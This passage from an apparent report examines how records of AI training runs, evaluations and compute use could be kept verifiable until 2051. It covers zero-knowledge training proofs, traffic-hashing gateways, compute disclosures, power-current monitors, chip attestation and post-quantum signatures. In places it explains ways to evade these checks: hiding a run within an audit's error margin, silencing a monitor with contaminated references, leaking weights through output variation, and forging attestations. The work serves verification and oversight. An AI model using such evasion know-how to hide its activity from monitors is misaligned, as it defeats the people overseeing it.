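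Deleting the rest avoids most of the storage cost, but it suits a verifier who arrives within weeks. One who arrives in 2051 could repeat only the checks that somebody happened to select in 2026, and could not investigate a new suspicion about any other part of the run.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the trainer commit, before training starts, to all the permitted data, a list of its sources, the code that prepared it and the eligibility rules. At each step the software produces a zero-knowledge proof that the step followed the declared procedure, without revealing the data. It then combines these proofs into a single short one. Checking that proof doesn't require re-running the training, which would greatly help someone without 2026 hardware. However, the method covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and only on a restricted set of parameters.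 Full training is still far too large for such proofs. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and the model in the invented case is 20,000 times larger.

Liu and Sharma's own method writes a signed entry for every update in a run. Each entry contains compact fingerprints of the weights and of the training software's working data, taken before and after the update, and hashes of the batch of training data. The "after" fingerprints in one entry must match the "before" fingerprints in the next, so an undeclared update in between would break the chain. The software also replays randomly chosen updates. The finished record can show that a particular document was in the training data or that it was absent, which a copyright holder might want to know decades later.

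The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a training run at the top of that range, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Those increases are modest for a research group, but a 19% delay would be hard to justify on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The larger worry for an archive is the program that signs the entries, which runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or alter it. To prevent this, the practical version relies on obfuscation, which makes the program's code deliberately hard to understand. Obfuscation has a poor history, and researchers broke the best-known early design for hiding a key this way within about two years. If somebody broke this program in 2035, they could produce a convincing record of a run that never took place. A verifier would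 then need separate evidence that a record existed before the program was broken.

### Recording a data centre's traffic

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, reports that more researchers now want to start by checking inference, the running of finished models, because checking training is technically harder. Lui warns against relying on inference checks alone. Inference is also convenient for record-keeping because its results are useful only once they leave the building where the model runs.

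*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. The gateway hashes the contents of all traffic in both directions and sends the verifier only the hashes. An optical splitter, a simple glass component that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of what the gateway sends. The operator can then confirm that it sent only correct hashes, and neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. The gateway also overwrites the adjustable parts of each packet's header with random numbers that both sides generated together, and releases packets on a fixed schedule, to stop headers and timing from carrying hidden messages. Each side records when the hashes arrive by its own clock, which is useful for an archive because neither has to rely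 on the other's timestamps.

The operator stores the traffic. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator has to produce the corresponding data for checking in a secure facility. The number of challenges needed doesn't grow with the size of the cluster. If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one false record. Random sampling works well for checking how a cluster was used in general, but it is much weaker for a dispute about one evaluation or one week, where the verifier has to challenge the records from that period directly.

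Storage is the main cost, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate it for 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. They assume the worst case, in which every token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging. A year of traffic would then fill 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). The hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The verifier would store another 200 petabytes of hashes. Keeping that year of traffic until 2051 would cost perhaps €110 million if the drives need replacing every five years and prices stay the same.

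Most of this data is packaging around the tokens. The tokens alone, at three bytes each, would take about 19 petabytes, and software could rebuild the packaging on request. But a hash covers the exact bytes that passed through the gateway, so the archive would also have to preserve the software that reproduces them. Using a single hash for every 150 packets would cut the verifier's share to little more than one petabyte.

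Grouping also protects secrets, because an outsider can guess the text behind the hash of a very short message. The paper estimates that one specialised chip working for a month could guess messages of up to about seven tokens, and it recommends at least ten tokens per message. On the same assumptions, ten tokens give a safety factor of about two billion, which is comfortable even for hashes that a rival state might keep for 25 years.

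Nobody has built the gateway. The only test was a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. The argument that the gateway is feasible relies on existing components, including a device from another research group that cleaned traffic at 100 gigabits per second. Even a complete record of traffic could conceal leaked data, because model outputs vary slightly for technical reasons. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could use this variation to leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Clean hashes from such a gateway would therefore be good evidence about the declared traffic but weaker evidence that no other data left the cluster.

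In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya places these taps in a larger system that separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. The taps are as simple as possible, and nobody can reprogram them. Evaluation happens later, in a sealed room inside the operator's facility, using software that the parties can change. This design suits long-lived records because a verifier could re-examine traffic from 2026 with the methods of 2040, and someone cheating in 2026 would have to guess what those methods might reveal.

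The operator adds a manifest, a list of claims about which hashes belong to which job. The operator also has to supply the details needed for a replay, such as the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions and how the work was split among chips. A replay also needs the number of requests that the chips processed together, which changes from moment to moment and is lost unless the operator logs it at the time.

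If the operator can't produce data that match a challenged hash, it fails the challenge outright. This rule is harsh for an old archive. CERN found silent damage in about one stored file in 1,500, and at that rate 3,200 challenges would hit about two damaged records even if the operator were honest. Cankaya recognises that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was fraud or a technical fault, and wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate one. An operator with several checked copies would be much better able to explain a mismatch.

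The system is some way from use. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that such tools are not ready to deploy today. That seems fair, since the designs still lack a working gateway.

### Accounting for a company's computing power

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) argues that AI companies should use their own records to report regularly how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers. Third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. They would have to check that the chips they can see are doing the declared work and that the company has no others.

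*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a database, kept by the company, with an entry for each piece of work. Every entry lists the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window, plus other fields that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Further fields in the entry |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner; code and datasets; links to any jobs and AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
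| Serving customers | Customer's key or login; model; tokens; transcript; whether the data feed into training |
| Internal use of models | Key; model; tokens; transcript; whether the data feed into training; link to any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner; model; tokens; transcript; link to the work it monitors |

Under zero-data-retention agreements, the company promises customers that it won't store their data, so it keeps no transcripts of their traffic. A later reader could tell which model these customers used and how much work it did, but not what the work was for.

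The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, sorts the work into what advances AI capabilities and what does not, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. It might publish the totals every two weeks, along with its conversion ratios, its methods, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. In one illustrative disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of the total and serving customers 19%. Dean and Larsen admit that the line around "capabilities" is hard to draw, so anyone reading the percentages in 2051 will also need the company's 2026 definition. The project descriptions may be the most useful part because they show how the company applied that definition.

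Dean and Larsen claim that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That could be accurate enough for their purpose, which is to see whether a company is slowing its research, but it is much less helpful in a dispute about a single model. Suppose that the developer in the invented case had enough chips for 4 × 10^26 operations in the period, and that the 6% refers to the company's total. The permitted error would be 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the 1.8 × 10^25 used in the whole disputed training run. An audited disclosure could therefore omit the entire run and still be within its stated accuracy. The database used to calculate the percentages would be much better evidence, provided someone had kept it.

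### Finding what nobody recorded

Some omissions can be detected within a single set of records. A missing sequence number reveals a deleted entry, and if a research job in the company's database names the agent that launched it, that agent should have an entry too. A customer who has kept a signed receipt can demand the matching record. But numbering can't reveal an action that bypassed the logging software, because that action never received a number. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* also warns that whoever holds the signing key can suppress recent entries before they go into a signed Merkle tree, or replace the whole log with an older valid copy. A customer's receipt would expose either one, provided the customer still has it.

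Larger gaps appear when two independent records disagree. If the registered chips could have done more work than the company's database records, the easiest explanation is that the chips were idle. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, idle capacity is 7%, which for the developer in the invented case would be 2.8 × 10^25 operations, again more than the disputed run. The idle-time figure therefore needs evidence beyond the company's own estimate.

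Electricity is one candidate, because a working chip draws current in a different pattern from an idle one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detection software learned only the current patterns of permitted work (inference and idling) and raised an alarm when the current departed from them. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

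This is a strong result, but the experiment used only one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade the detector. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 GPUs would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, and investigators would need a way to sort them.

The recordings of permitted work mattered as much as the monitoring. When they left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so the mistake was obvious. In another version, the software had learned from text generation alone, but the recordings used to set its alarm threshold also included idling. That monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and gave no false alarms. Someone reading its output in an archive 25 years later would see what looked like proof of good behaviour. Training that takes place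 during the reference recording can also keep the monitor from raising alarms.

Kimpson suggests testing the monitor with work that the verifier knows to be training. The sound monitor flagged all of it and the silent one flagged 0.17%, but the test does not expose every contaminated reference. An archive of power records should therefore include the reference recordings and the results of such tests. Raw measurements would be better, since a later verifier could analyse them again. However, at the experiment's sampling rate, each GPU produces about 12.6 terabytes a year, or about 1,260 petabytes for 100,000 GPUs.

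Cross-checks fail when the records share a source. If one scheduling program supplies both the company's database and its bills, a job that the program missed will be absent from both, and the comparison will show no discrepancy. Chips that are missing from the registry and out of the probes' reach won't cause a discrepancy either. OpenAI could rebuild some of its missing account-log entries because its other databases still existed, but somebody who discovers a 2026 discrepancy in 2051 will probably have no such database and nobody to ask. It therefore makes sense to compare the records while both are fresh, and to archive the comparison with any explanation the company gave.

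Compute accounting cannot reveal missing evaluations. Suppose the developer ran its test of 500 dangerous requests ten times and filed only the best result. With answers of about 1,000 tokens, each run would take roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, or a few minutes on one modern chip. That is about one two-billionth of the developer's capacity, so neither a power meter nor an audited percentage would show the nine missing runs.

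Medicine had a similar problem with drug companies that published only their favourable trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. Registration doesn't force anyone to report a bad result, but an unreported trial still leaves a public entry with no result. Neither Inspect nor *Every Eval Ever* requires testers to announce a run before they know its result.

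## How long a chip's signed statement can be checked

Trusting a log written by the developer's own software means trusting that the developer was honest when it was written. Attestation shifts part of that trust to the company that made the processor, because the chip signs its statement with a key that the chip's owner should be unable to reach. If the developer in the invented case had used attestation for its evaluation, the verifier in 2051 would have a second source for what ran in 2026. But checking the statement requires certificates, reference lists and often online services from the manufacturer, and few of these are likely to last 25 years.

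### From measurement to decision

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the roles that most descriptions of attestation now use. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational guide that does not prescribe a format.

When the machine is switched on, a small program in read-only memory hashes the next program before starting it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and, in some designs, the evaluation software. These hashes are the "measurements". A protected part of the chip signs them with its key, and the signed set is the "evidence". The protected part has to be separate from the software it measures, because otherwise that software could forge its own measurements.

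A signature from an unknown key proves little, so the manufacturer issues a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Somebody also has to publish reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce. An appraiser checks the signature and certificates, compares the chip's measurements with the reference values, and applies a policy (for instance, on how old the firmware may be). The appraiser then signs a result. The RFC calls the appraiser the "Verifier" and whoever acts on the result the "Relying Party". In the invented case, an auditor could do the appraisal in 2026, and the person checking the record in 2051 would rely on the auditor's result.

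The RFC describes two ways to organise the appraisal. In the "passport" model, the machine gets a signed result from the appraiser and can show it to anyone. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to an appraiser. The passport model suits an archive better because the signed result can remain after the appraiser is gone. The result is also easier to read later because, unlike raw evidence, it need not differ between manufacturers.

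The evidence is hard to date because in many protected environments the only clock is outside the protected area, so the chip can't rely on it. To address this, the appraiser usually sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, which the chip includes in what it signs. This shows that the chip signed after the appraiser created the nonce. An outside timestamp on the result shows that the chip signed before a certain time, and together they can narrow the time of signing to a few minutes. The measurements themselves may be older, since a machine can save values from start-up and sign them much later.

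### What the statement proves about an AI workload

Attestation is already used in cloud computing, where customers want to keep their data from the company that owns the servers. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, attestation can give an outsider proof that nobody has tampered with the code on the chips, that the expected model has loaded, and that both are running in an encrypted environment. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that would link each output to a particular set of weights.

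If the 2026 evaluation log came with a sound statement containing hashes of the model, the test and the answers, the developer could not have secretly tested a safer model instead. But a measurement only identifies a program. To know what the program did, the verifier needs its source code and a way to confirm that this code produces the measured hash. The verifier also couldn't tell from the statement whether the test was any good or whether the developer ran other tests elsewhere.

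Training runs are harder to cover, because a large one uses thousands of chips and each chip's statement covers only that chip. The RFC allows a "lead" machine to collect evidence from the others and add a description of how they fit together. The verifier would then depend on the lead machine's account of which chips took part. Even complete statements from all of those chips would not rule out further training on other chips, so they could not show by themselves that the run stayed below 10^26 operations. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current systems are typically impractical for large-scale training, or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

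### Safety tests inside an enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) presents a working prototype for evaluations where the developer won't give the auditor its weights and the auditor won't give the developer its test questions, in case the developer trains on them. Both instead send encrypted files to an enclave, a sealed-off environment inside a computer that the computer's owner cannot look into.

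The enclave publishes a signed statement of the software it is running and a fresh public key. The developer and the auditor check the statement and use the key to encrypt the model and the test. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a transparency log. Later, a user can talk to the model in another enclave, which confirms that the model's hash matches the audited one.

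The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It answered 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations.

| | Enclave on an ordinary processor | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
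| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by the paper's prices, that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave, and the ratio with the enclave is about 48. The enclave slowed the work by only a tenth but doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the remaining gap comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU version with the same protections to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected work.

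Even the prototype is affordable for a small test. Generating 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each in the enclave would cost about $29 instead of 60 cents and take three days instead of 41 minutes. The limit on model size matters more. The model in the invented case is 25 times larger than the one in the prototype, and the score would apply to a compressed copy. The design lets an enclave certify that the copy came from the full model, but the two can still behave differently. The uncompressed model in the GPU test scored 7.5 percentage points higher on the exam questions, and compression explains part of that gap.

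A more basic drawback of the design for an archive is that the test code releases only a single overall result. A verifier in 2051 would have a trustworthy score and several hashes but no answers to re-mark. Repeating the test would be possible only if the developer had kept the weights and the auditor had kept the questions. However, the enclave issues its opening statement before anyone knows the result. If that statement also went into the log, an audit that started but never reported a score would leave a trace, much like a registered medical trial with no published result.

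Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court to prove that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit. They also note that everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Running the same audit on hardware from several vendors would let people choose later which vendor to trust. This would be valuable for a record that has to last 25 years, since one vendor's chips may turn out to be flawed. It would also weaken secrecy, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the model and the questions.

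### Certificates from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a chain of three certificates for its server processors. Intel's chain has a similar structure but uses different algorithms and dates.

| Certificate | Algorithm of its key | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| AMD root, one per product line | RSA, 4,096 bits | 25 years |
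| AMD intermediate | RSA, 4,096 bits | 25 years |
| AMD individual chip | ECDSA, 384 bits | 7 years |
| Intel root | ECDSA, 256 bits | May 2018 to December 2049 |
| Intel signer of reference data | ECDSA, 256 bits | 7 years (May 2018 to May 2025, then replaced) |

A large enough quantum computer could forge RSA and ECDSA signatures, the two most common kinds of digital signature. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, signs with a 384-bit ECDSA key built in at the factory. AMD's specification does not provide for a post-quantum key at any level of the chain.

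Every AMD root certificate that existed when the specification appeared in January 2025 will have expired by January 2050, and Intel's expires a few weeks before that. The verifier in 2051 would therefore find every certificate in both chains expired. Standard software will reject them, so the verifier will need other evidence that the chip signed before they expired.

AMD creates a chip's certificate on request and doesn't store a copy. A request in December 2026 would produce a certificate valid until December 2033, and a request in 2035 could produce a fresh one for the same chip if AMD still offered the service. Each certificate applies to only one combination of chip and firmware, because the signing key changes when the firmware does. A worked example on an IETF wiki shows how the appraiser compares the firmware versions in the chip's statement with those in the certificate. It also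 shows that AMD's service can't list its chips, so anyone who wants a certificate has to know the chip's hardware number, which would be hard to find out once the chip has gone. The certificate in the example takes up only 1,350 bytes, so it makes sense to save it with the statement.

### How a statement stops being checkable

Intel has already shut down one service that people needed to check chips' signed statements. In its older attestation system for SGX, a type of enclave, customers sent a chip's evidence to Intel's servers, which appraised it and returned a signed report. Intel warned customers in advance in its *End of Life Announcement*, limited access to the test version in September 2024, and shut down every version on 2 April 2025. It explained that many of the chips were no longer supported and that newer ones used a different system.

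Anyone who had saved Intel's signed reports could still check the signatures, but people who had kept only the raw evidence no longer had anywhere to send it to be verified. This was only about ten years after the first SGX chips went on sale.

With Intel's replacement, chips sign with ECDSA, and customers can appraise the signed statements themselves using certificates and reference data from Intel. Intel wrote in a 2022 support article that data-centre customers had moved to this method because it gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. An archive with the right files could make the same check without contacting Intel.

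The files and software still need attention. In 2025 Kimura, a customer at Datachain, asked on Intel's forum whether Intel would replace the certificate that signs the reference data before it expired that May. Datachain's system tracked the expiry date of every such file. An Intel moderator replied that Intel had issued a new certificate that day. Scott_R_Intel announced in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3* that two older versions of the service supplying the certificates would close on 30 April 2026, six months later than planned. Intel also expects to stop updating the Windows version of its attestation software by the end of 2026, but the Linux version will continue.

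The loss of reference values can be harder to notice. Without the list that matches measurements to programs, a verifier can't tell which program a measurement refers to. NVIDIA provides reference values for its drivers and firmware through an online service, and an archive would have to save the right ones at the time. For the evaluation software, Schnabl and colleagues would publish the enclave's software and build instructions so that anyone can rebuild it and compare the hash. This is a good safeguard as long as the old programming tools still run.

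Revocation is harder to interpret than expiry. If a manufacturer revokes a certificate in 2030, a statement signed in 2026 may still be sound, depending on when the problem began. The archive therefore needs to record the reason for the revocation and its date. AMD publishes a revocation list for each product line, but it gives every chip certificate the same serial number, zero. Standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, so AMD's list is better suited to revoking a whole product line's intermediate certificate than a single chip's certificate.

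An appraisal can also change without any revocation. The revision history of Intel's technical guide lists new attestation responses for three security advisories between March 2022 and February 2023. The same evidence could pass before an advisory and fail afterwards. If researchers later discover that keys could be extracted from a generation of chips, a statement from one of those chips loses most of its value if it has no timestamp from before the discovery, because a forger could have made it at any time.

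### Checked in 2026 or first checked in 2051

Most of these problems are much less serious if someone appraised the evidence while everything still worked and had the result timestamped.

| What has happened by 2051 | If an auditor checked and timestamped the statement in 2026 | If nobody checks it until 2051 |
|---|---|---|
| The certificates have expired | They were valid when it mattered | The verifier needs other proof that the chip signed in time |
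| The manufacturer has closed its service | The auditor no longer needs it | The verifier needs saved copies of every certificate |
| The reference values have disappeared | The auditor's result can name the software | The measurements can't be matched to a program |
| Someone can forge the chip's signature | The dated result still counts, if its own protection has held | The statement could be a recent forgery |
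| The auditor was careless or dishonest | The result is misleading | Nobody relied on the auditor |

The last row is a reason to keep the raw evidence as well as the auditor's result. The verifier can then rely on the result or, if the auditor's reputation has since suffered, check the chip's own signature. The complete set would be the evidence, the certificates, the revocation lists, the reference values and the result, all under one timestamp. These files would probably take up a few megabytes at most, a tiny fraction of the size of the weights.

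Timestamping the raw evidence and certificates without checking them would also help. A forgery from 2049 could not carry a genuine 2026 timestamp, so the verifier could do the first appraisal in 2051 with less reason to worry about forgery. But some errors are easy to fix only if they are found early. If the auditor had found in 2026 that the evaluation software's measurement was missing from the reference list, the developer could have supplied it the same day.

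A timestamp doesn't protect a statement signed in 2026 if someone was already exploiting a flaw in the chip then. If chip makers learn in 2035 that the flaw had existed all along, the verifier has to consider who could have known about it in 2026. A developer with a small security team probably couldn't have, but a government might have, so treaty records need evidence beyond the chip's signed statement.

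### Equipment that nobody can update

In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, and warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). The main concern was cryptography set at the factory. The agency gave hardware roots of trust and firmware signatures as examples, because owners may be unable to change either one later (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). A hardware root of trust is the part of a device that the rest of the device relies on but does not check.

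AMD, for example, ties the public half of its RSA root key to each processor, so the chip depends on RSA for its whole life. Ounsworth (2025), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a contribution to an online discussion among cryptographers, proposed the phrase "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for devices of this kind. If someone could eventually forge the manufacturer's signature, such a device might accept false firmware as genuine, and no update could fix it.

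*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order also requires federal agencies to complete the change by 2030 instead of 2035. Neither rule covers private AI companies' data centres. These companies typically plan to use a server for five or six years, so one bought in late 2026 could still be signing statements with ECDSA in 2032, two years after the federal agencies' deadline.

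Today's statements can still be useful despite the warning. The NSA and two other US bodies said that recent advances, including newly disclosed weaknesses in the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Keenan Skelly, the chief executive of a security company, told gHale that the NSA was recommending the same algorithms as before and had changed only the timetable. An archive can have today's statements checked now, without waiting for better chips, and protect the results with newer algorithms that it can replace later. The chip's own signature then has to remain secure only until the archive's protection is in place. Statements that stay unchecked on the developer's servers until somebody wants them are at greater risk.

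### Whether a state can rely on its rival's chips

A chip's signed statement may not convince a rival state even on the day it's signed. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training and each offered signed statements from its chips, each would worry that the other had tampered with the hardware, since the other keeps the chips in its own buildings and has as much time as it likes. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 guide by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to its own earlier report, warns that chip makers didn't design current protections to stop a well-resourced attacker from getting at a chip's key.

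Inspectors also have to trust the manufacturer. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so a Chinese inspector would have to believe that none of them had helped the US government create a false certificate. Birkholz and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the process of putting keys into chips can forge evidence. Some manufacturers generate the keys outside the chip and copy them in, so outsiders have to trust the factory as well as the design.

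Optimists and pessimists differ mainly on how far these weaknesses can be reduced. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes protected environments for evaluations between states, where each side can confirm which model was tested without seeing the other's secrets. It expected basic versions soon, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a determined state. *AViD Workshop 2026* is more sceptical. It concludes that statements generated inside a data centre the adversary controls are unlikely to be enough by themselves, and that outside measurements, such as power use, would be harder to manipulate in some ways. The network gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed avoids the problem because neither side has to trust the other's processor.

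The sceptics seem to be right about today's hardware. A regulator overseeing domestic companies has an easier task, since it can send inspectors, demand documents and punish fraud. MIRI notes that these companies also tend to be less willing than foreign states to break the rules. A chip's statement may therefore be quite good evidence for a domestic regulator but weak evidence in a treaty dispute.

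One proposal is to enclose the hardware so that nobody can tamper with it unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a separate secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and checks its work. The two share an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The report estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The monitoring processor could be much simpler than an AI chip, which should make it easier to secure. Speakers at the 2026 workshop still presented tamper detection as research. They hoped to make secret tampering harder but did not promise to prevent it.

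An enclosure deals only with tampering by the owner. Researchers at the workshop discussed reassuring the other side about the manufacturer through open designs that both states could inspect. A state would still have to confirm that the finished chip matches the design. Governments willing to let foreign inspectors into their data centres can replace some of this technology with physical inspections.

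For old records, the seal matters less than the inspection reports. The verifier in 2051 can't examine an enclosure that was scrapped in 2032, but could read that inspectors from both sides found it intact in 2027, 2029 and 2031. Those reports would support the chip's statements up to the last inspection. If nobody inspected the enclosure again before it left the building, the statements from its final year would have much weaker support. The key also stays in the chip after its owner stops using it, so inspectors would need to see the chip destroyed or make sure that all its statements already had timestamps.

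## Choosing a signature scheme for an archive

The owner of a chip can't replace the algorithm built into it, but an archive can choose how to sign its own records. Signature schemes fall into three families, each of which would fail if somebody solved a particular mathematical problem. The developer in the invented case has to guess which problem will still be unsolved in 2051. That became harder at the end of 2026, when AI companies reported weaknesses in some of today's cryptography and Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the main replacement for it.

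### RSA and elliptic curves

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. In a toy example, the primes are 3 and 11, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the secret key is 7. To sign the number 4, the developer raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check the signature by raising 16 to the 3rd power and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original number. But anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate the secret key and sign whatever they like. Real keys use a product with more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to split one that long with an ordinary computer.

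Elliptic-curve schemes, such as ECDSA and Ed25519, use points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. The public key is the point the signer gets by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times. Finding that number from the public key is so hard that much shorter keys are enough. The two most common curves, P-256 and the one behind Ed25519, use 256-bit numbers, and P-384 uses 384-bit numbers.

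Both problems contain a hidden repeating pattern. If you divide 5, 5², 5³ and so on by 33, for instance, the remainders repeat every ten steps, and the length of that cycle can be used to find the factors 3 and 11. For a real key, the cycle is too long for an ordinary computer to find. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could find it quickly for both RSA and elliptic curves. Nobody has built one large enough, but longer keys would not help much if somebody did. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, recalls that engineers expected P-256 and P-384 to be broken at about the same time, so Google's certificate authority, which Hurst founded, chose P-256 for its speed.

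### Forging old signatures and reading old secrets

A quantum computer would threaten encrypted data and signed data in different ways. Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that both ends of a connection can upgrade next year, but whoever recorded the old traffic still has it. A forged signature, by contrast, does harm only if somebody accepts it. Once a website stops using an old key and browsers reject it, nobody gains much by forging its signatures.

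This is why most organisations have replaced their encryption before their signatures. But a forger has much more time to attack an archive, because a verifier in 2051 will still want to accept a signature from 2026. The forger needs only the public key, which the archive has to preserve for honest verifiers, and doesn't need to have copied any old logs.

A broken scheme would also help a developer disown a true record. The developer could claim that the signature on an embarrassing evaluation log was forged, since anyone could have forged it.

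### Structured lattices

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first general-purpose post-quantum signature standards in August 2024. Of these, most organisations are adopting ML-DSA, which depends on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In algebraic terms, the public key gives a long list of equations in which the unknowns are the signer's secret numbers, but each equation is wrong by a small random amount. School algebra would find the secrets if the equations were exact, but the errors make every known method impractically slow, even on a quantum computer.

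ML-DSA handles its numbers in blocks of 256, and the equations within a block follow a fixed pattern. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that this structure makes such schemes more efficient and that the most practical attacks essentially ignore it. Cryptographers have therefore assumed that a structured lattice is as hard to break as a generic one of similar size. Anthropic's new work puts that assumption in doubt.

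### Signatures made from hashes alone

The third family needs only a good hash function. In the simplest scheme, the signer generates two random numbers for each bit of a record's hash and publishes the hash of each number. To sign the record, the signer reveals the first number in each pair if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. A forger would have to work out an unrevealed number from its published hash. Quantum computers would speed up that search, but not nearly enough to make forgery practical with a 256-bit hash.

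Each set of numbers is safe for only one signature. A second signature from the same set reveals more of the secrets, and two are enough to make forgery feasible, according to NIST's standard for LMS and XMSS, two schemes of this type. In both schemes, the signer therefore prepares many one-time keys in advance and joins them in a Merkle tree, whose root serves as the public key. A tree with 20 levels provides about a million signatures. The schemes are "stateful", meaning the signer has to keep track of which one-time keys it has used.

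That requirement is hard to meet in an archive, where people routinely make and restore backups. If a technician restores the signing machine from last week's backup, its counter returns to last week's value and the machine reuses the one-time keys it has used since. Copying the key to a second machine could also cause reuse. For this reason, NIST requires special hardware that prevents the secret key from being exported. If the device breaks, its unused keys are lost, but anyone can still check the signatures it has already made.

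Reusing a one-time key leaves evidence, because each signature includes the key's number. A verifier with the whole archive could search for two records with the same number. In a single tree, the verifier would need to distrust only the signatures with that number. A verifier who received just one of the two records could not detect the reuse. An archive that uses LMS or XMSS should therefore keep a complete list of the key numbers and the records signed with each key.

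SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised alongside ML-DSA, doesn't need a counter. It has so many keys that the signer can in effect pick one at random each time, and each key that signs records can safely be reused a few times. Its signatures are larger and take longer to produce. The sizes below are in bytes, follow from the NIST standards, and exclude the packaging that certificates add.

| Scheme | Fails if somebody can | Public key | Signature |
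|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 3,072 bits | Split the product of two primes | 384 | 384 |
| Ed25519 | Count steps on a 256-bit curve | 32 | 64 |
| ECDSA, P-256 | Count steps on a 256-bit curve | 64 | 64 |
| ECDSA, P-384 | Count steps on a 384-bit curve | 96 | 96 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Solve structured-lattice problems | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Solve structured-lattice problems | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Solve structured-lattice problems | 2,592 | 4,627 |
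| SLH-DSA-128s (small) | Break the hash function | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA-128f (fast) | Break the hash function | 32 | 17,088 |
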